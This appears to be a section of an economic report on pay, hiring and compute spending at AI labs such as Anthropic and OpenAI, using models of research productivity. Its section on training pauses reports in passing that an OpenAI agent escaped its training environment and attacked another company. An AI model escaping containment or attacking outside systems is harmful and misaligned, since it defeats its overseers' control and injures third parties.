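Epoch AI estimates that most researchers at frontier labs earn around a million dollars a year, compared with roughly $50,000 for a university postdoc. Its estimate for ordinary lab researchers comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay, and its estimate for superstars comes from news reports. According to The Verge, OpenAI's special awards in August 2025 were worth millions of dollars for top researchers and hundreds of thousands for many engineers. The difference suggests that OpenAI was more worried about losing researchers than engineers, or that Meta was trying harder to hire researchers.

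Both cover a single point in time, so they show that research taste pays better than engineering but not whether the gap is growing. The best evidence that it is growing is still Meta's offers, which went to a few dozen people at most.

No evidence in this report shows that pay has fallen for any particular role. The closest is a 20–30% drop in Anthropic's average cost per person during 2026, which has several possible explanations.

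A shift towards cheaper roles could explain only a small part of the drop. The technical share of Anthropic's workforce fell by only five percentage points over nearly two years. If non-technical staff cost half as much as technical staff, this would lower the average by about 3%. Hiring more experienced and fewer junior technical staff should have raised the average.

Different accounting is a more likely explanation. The first-half figure of $3.2 billion may include costs that the third-quarter figure of $1.7 billion leaves out, such as payroll taxes on stock or part of the donation matching. The timing of stock awards could also matter, because a company may make large grants in one quarter and few in the next.

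*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports profit margins that allow a partial check. Anthropic's adjusted margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charges, was 19% in the second quarter. This implies that those two costs totaled about $1.2 billion. In the third quarter, stock-based pay alone was $1.07 billion. If the donation charges were negligible in the second quarter, total stock-based pay fell slightly while the number of staff grew by at least a fifth. If the charges were several hundred million dollars, stock-based pay rose, possibly faster than the number of staff.

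Stock pay per person at Anthropic may have fallen, but the apparent fall could equally be a result of bookkeeping. Even a real fall wouldn't look much like the collapse in the third prediction, which should start with engineers. If the average fell because new employees received smaller grants than earlier ones, that wouldn't show which skills AI had made less valuable.

A better test would follow pay for the same job at the same level over several years. California requires employers to list salary ranges in job ads, so anyone who has saved the labs' old ads could do this for base salary. If engineers' ranges had stopped rising while senior researchers' ranges kept rising, that would be the first real sign that the value of the two skills was diverging. But stock seems to make up nearly two thirds of average compensation at Anthropic, and job ads don't give its value, so a lab could cut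 an engineer's total pay substantially without changing the advertised salary.

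## Whether people or computing power limit research, and other explanations for the hiring and pay

Labs do research with people and computing power, and the effect of cheaper AI on researchers depends partly on how well one of these inputs can replace the other. Extra research labour stays useful if careful thought can make up for a shortage of chips. But if every idea needs a large test run, labs soon lack the computing power to make use of extra labour, and researchers whom AI can replace become nearly worthless to them.

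### Estimating the elasticity from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, with data from 2014 to 2024. In their model, the speed at which algorithms improve depends on how good they already are and on research effort, a CES function of research compute K and labour L. Nobody can observe research effort directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what the labs bought. A lab that does its research as cheaply as possible chooses compute and staff so that

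ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + a constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If staff become 1% more expensive relative to chips and labs respond with 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and compute per employee rose even faster. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes.

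But labs may have bought more compute per person because the models they were studying got bigger. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that replaces compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its leading models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. This version estimates σ at −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

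| Data or method | Observations | σ using compute | σ using large experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted for possible reverse causation | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

A σ of 0.89 makes compute and labour mild complements, so Whitfill and Wu aren't quite right to describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But the estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so the data can't distinguish it from 1. They can't distinguish the estimate for 2020 onwards from 1 either.

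The weakest data are on research compute, which the labs don't publish. Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every lab in every year. They acknowledge that this makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption.

It also changes what the second version measures. Research compute is now training compute divided by three, and the regression already controls for training compute. So the estimate of σ depends only on whether labs with the same training compute employ fewer people when staff are expensive relative to chips. In this sample they don't, but that is very weak evidence about how well people can make up for a lack of experiments.

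The headcounts include salespeople and administrators, and many of the wages come from job ads and sites where employees report their pay. Compute, wages and staff also mostly moved in one direction over the decade, so the 27 observations contain much less information than 27 independent ones would. We can't determine from this sample which version is right, and it is probably too small to estimate σ precisely in either.

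*Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) argues that AI's value for research depends on how much the results for one idea reveal about others. If they reveal nothing, researchers can find good ideas only by testing them, and computing power limits the pace. A good researcher can skip most of the bad ideas when results are more informative. σ could then be high for some kinds of AI research and low for others.

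### What each estimate would mean for researchers

Suppose AI gives a lab ten times as much research labour while its compute stays the same, and that compute and labour have equal weights and start out equal. If σ is 2.58, research effort rises 4.6-fold and the marginal product of a researcher falls by about a quarter. If σ is 0.1, research effort rises by only 8% and the marginal product falls almost to zero.

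In this model AI does everything a researcher does, so the ceiling on pay falls under both values of σ, but by different amounts. With a σ of 2.58, even a hundredfold increase in labour lowers it by only a third.

Neither estimate implies that labs would hire more people. A lab with a high σ would spend more on research labour as that labour got cheaper, but the labour getting cheaper is work done by AI.

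Whitfill and Wu also treat all labour as equally good, which leaves out research taste. If compute limits research, someone who gets 1% more out of every experiment contributes as much as 1% more experiment compute. A σ near zero would therefore be very bad for people who only implement experiments and very good for those who choose them well, until AI can choose them equally well.

### Apple-picking and the value of one more researcher

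Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, leave compute out and look at how quickly researchers run out of things to find. They compare possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach every apple. AI agents pick faster for the same money, but reach only the lower branches, which hold a share λ of the apples. After a lab spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of apples left is

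λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H),

where r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The part before the plus sign is the low apples and the part after it is the high ones.

The exponentials come from assuming that researchers work independently and find improvements in proportion to how many are left. Suppose 100 researchers find half of the possible improvements in a year. Each additional 100 would find half of what remained, so the sixth hundred would add less than 2% of the total. If all the improvements together are worth $10 billion, the first researcher adds $69 million. The 576th adds $1.28 million, about what an Anthropic employee costs per year, so the lab should stop hiring there.

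If the improvements become ten times as valuable, the lab should hire only 332 more people, an increase of 58%. Staff should therefore grow fairly slowly as research becomes more valuable. Anthropic's technical staff grew about fivefold in under two years, much faster than this example would predict even with the company's revenue growth. One likely reason is that Anthropic works in more than one area of research, and a new product or a chip project has its own easy improvements to find.

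The model can also explain why a lab might pay a few people far more than the rest, if we extend it so that some people have limited reach too. Suppose ordinary researchers can reach 80% of the apples and exceptional ones can reach all of them, and both search at the same speed. On an untouched tree, an exceptional researcher finds 1.25 times as many apples as an ordinary one. Once the lab has picked 95% of the apples that ordinary researchers can reach, an exceptional researcher finds six times as many.

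Cheap agents also widen this gap, because picking the low apples leaves less for ordinary researchers to find, whoever picks them. The exceptional researcher also finds fewer apples, only 24% as many as on the untouched tree, so the value of their work rises only if each improvement becomes worth more. In the third prediction, by contrast, automation itself makes the remaining human work more valuable.

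In this model, agents don't replace people until they can reach the whole tree. In one example, $1 billion of human effort would leave 37% of the apples unpicked, while agents can reach only 80% of the apples but pick ten times as fast as people for the same money. The lab should then spend its first $358 million on agents and everything after that on people. If agents can reach 95% of the apples, the lab should switch to people after $514 million. Each better generation of agents brings a burst of improvements, after which extra spending goes to people again. This is closest to the first prediction, in which labs keep hiring.

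Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes from early 2026, when agents could improve a leading algorithm by about as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running a second agent didn't double the gain. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, a training method that people invented cut training time by 21%, while two of the AI-assisted changes cut it by about 1% each.

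They also expected pretraining to be hard for agents, because testing whether a change works at scale takes a long and expensive run. OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen unusually fast. Either agents became able to do much more of this work during 2026, or people made most of those gains, as gw argues.

The model has two other gaps that matter for the labs. It leaves out AI's help to human researchers, which most of METR's evidence on Anthropic is about. It also assumes that human discoveries never open up new, easy discoveries for agents to make.

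### Spending on people and on computing

Anthropic spent 486% more on staff in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes, which implies spending of about $540 million in the first half of 2025. Figures for compute and infrastructure come from EconoTimes and, for the third quarter, from Sacra's company profile of Anthropic (2026).

| Period | Staff | Compute and infrastructure | Compute spending per dollar spent on staff |
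|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about $0.54 billion | $2.33 billion | $4.30 |
| First half of 2026 | $3.15 billion | $8.95 billion | $2.80 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion | $9.86 billion | $5.80 |

Until mid-2026, Anthropic's spending on staff grew faster than its spending on compute. Much of that growth was in stock, which costs the company no cash, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people were becoming the scarcer input. Stock-based compensation rose by $1.9 billion, so all other staff costs in the first half of 2026 were at most $1.25 billion, about a seventh of compute spending.

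The jump in the third quarter partly reflects higher prices. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, and Rijo quotes the company as saying that this "costs significantly more" than compute on long contracts. If it cost twice as much, Anthropic would have spent about $4.30 on compute at long-contract prices for every dollar it spent on staff, the same as in early 2025. A company that pays such a premium is short of computing power, though it may need the chips for customers rather than research.

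The gap between compute spending and staff costs will probably widen. Sacra puts Anthropic's commitments for the 12 months after September 2026 at $69.8 billion, almost entirely for compute. That is about ten times Anthropic's annualized staff costs in the third quarter.

OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The Wall Street Journal's figures for stock pay imply about $6 billion for the same year. So OpenAI paid Microsoft somewhat less than three times what it granted its staff in stock. (Some of the money may not have been for compute, since Microsoft also gets a share of OpenAI's revenue.)

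The share of this compute that went to research is the most useful number here and the least certain. Suppose half of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 served customers. If the rest was split one quarter to experiments and three quarters to training, as in Whitfill and Wu's data, experiments cost $1.1 billion. With the opposite split, they cost $3.4 billion. Technical staff, who are 56% of the company, cost about $1.8 billion if they were paid the company average. We therefore can't say whether Anthropic spent more on experiments or on technical staff.

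But even the lower figure can justify very high pay for good research taste. At these rates, a researcher who got 1% more out of every experiment would be worth $22–67 million a year in experiment compute. One of Meta's reported offers in 2025 averaged $62.5 million a year. Expensive compute could therefore explain an offer of that size even if AI had automated none of the research.

### Revenue growth

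Some other explanations for the hiring and pay don't need a takeoff model either. The simplest is that the labs had many more customers. Anthropic's yearly revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the year to September 2026, it was about $35 billion.

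This explains most of the growth in total staff and the shift towards sales, customer support and finance. It also explains much of the rise in revenue per employee. Revenue in that year was about 90 times the 2024 figure, and no company can recruit and train 90 times as many people in under two years. Revenue per employee would therefore have risen sharply even if AI had not done any of the employees' work.

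Revenue explains the early hiring less well. Anthropic had about 300 staff in late 2023, when its annual revenue was roughly $137,000 per employee, so investors were paying for most of that hiring. Revenue also doesn't explain Meta's offers, since Meta was trying to catch up in AI. A lab with more money can better afford to train juniors, so revenue growth doesn't explain why their share of Anthropic's technical hires would fall.

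A slowdown in revenue growth would help show whether revenue or automation has more effect on hiring, and one may have started. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. If revenue drives hiring, hiring should weaken first in sales and support, and later in engineering. If automation matters more, engineer hiring should weaken even in quarters when revenue and sales hiring are both growing fast. A first test would need only monthly hires by role from before and after the third quarter.

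### A race between well-funded companies

Labs might also hire and pay as they do because they fear losing to rivals. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic says rivals will beat it unless it gets AI to improve AI. Anthropic also has $131 billion on hand to compete with. It needs most of that for chips, but the full amount would pay all its staff for 19 years at the third-quarter rate.

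Its competitors are raising money too. Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). New companies can also bid for the same researchers. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up working on self-improving AI, raised $650 million, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. That amount could pay 20 people $30 million each for a year.

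Competition for staff is the best explanation for what happened to pay in summer 2025. OpenAI gave special awards to many of its own staff within weeks of Meta's offers, and AI's ability to do research did not change that abruptly.

The race between labs might also explain part of the fall in junior hiring, because a lab in a hurry prefers people who are useful immediately. But the labs were already racing in 2024 and early 2025, and Anthropic's junior postings fell particularly sharply only after December 2025. A race also doesn't explain why a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

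To distinguish competition between labs from automation, we could look at engineers whose work AI does well but whom several labs still want. Competition should raise their pay along with everyone else's, while under the third prediction their pay should fall behind pay for research taste. We could also look at what happens to top pay after a major bidder drops out. It should fall if competition was holding it up, but much less if adding a researcher had come to contribute more and several other labs were still bidding.

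### Rising share prices

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May 2026. A higher valuation can raise the recorded cost of new share awards, but it doesn't change the recorded cost of shares that staff already hold. If a lab gives every new engineer the same number of shares while its valuation rises, it records a higher cost for each successive hire.

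This probably explains much of the rise in Anthropic's cost per person. If the company averaged about 1,200 staff in the first half of 2025, each cost roughly $75,000 a month, about half the figure a year later. Growth in headcount alone can't double the cost per person, although EconoTimes reports that Anthropic attributed the increases in both stock and cash pay to headcount.

Cash pay rose by only $510 million, or about $480,000 a year for each additional employee. If cash pay per person was the same in both years, stock pay per person roughly tripled. Anthropic's valuation rose about sixfold between March 2025 and February 2026, so even if the company had halved the number of shares it gave each person, the value of an award would still have about tripled, without the company deciding that anyone's work was worth more.

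Anthropic also launched a sale in February 2026 in which staff could sell $5–6 billion of their shares. If buyers in such a sale pay more than the shares' fair value, US accounting rules may require the company to record part of the price as pay. That could be another reason cost per person was higher in the first half of 2026 than in the third quarter.

Share prices don't explain which people the labs hired, including why the proportion of juniors fell. They help explain headcount only indirectly, because valuable shares let a lab recruit without spending cash.

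The best test would be to compare, from year to year, the salary and number of shares that a lab gives new staff in the same role and at the same level. If the number of shares is flat or falling and salaries are stable, the rise in pay comes from the share price. If researchers receive more shares than before and engineers fewer, the lab has changed its view of what the two skills are worth. Google DeepMind would be a useful comparison, because its parent's share price rose far less than Anthropic's.

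### Pauses in training

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had slowed development of new models. It had paused reinforcement training of its Astra models for two weeks and put later training plans on hold (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). An OpenAI agent had escaped its training environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

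The pause can't explain most of the changes in hiring and pay, because they happened before it. Meta made its offers a year earlier, Anthropic's technical teams were discussing lower demand for juniors in January 2026, and OpenAI's reported plan to reach 8,000 staff dates from March. Anthropic's growth up to September wasn't a response to a pause of its own either. It urged an industry-wide pause in June (Fortune, 2026), but Mowshowitz reads its filing as ruling out slowing down unilaterally.

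Pauses could matter more for hiring and pay data from late 2026 onwards. A lab that stops a large training run needs fewer people to run it for a while, and more for security and monitoring. The lab could use the freed chips for experiments, which would make good researchers more productive if a shortage of computing power had been limiting their work. More slowdowns are possible, since Anthropic stated in its amended filing, which Rijo quotes, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Meeting that definition would trigger further safety rules.

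If OpenAI's engineer hiring turns out to have dropped after August, the cause could be the safety pause rather than the second prediction starting to come true. Comparing OpenAI's job listings with Anthropic's over the same months would help distinguish the two, because only OpenAI paused. Waiting would also help, since the lost jobs should come back once training is back to normal unless AI has taken them over.
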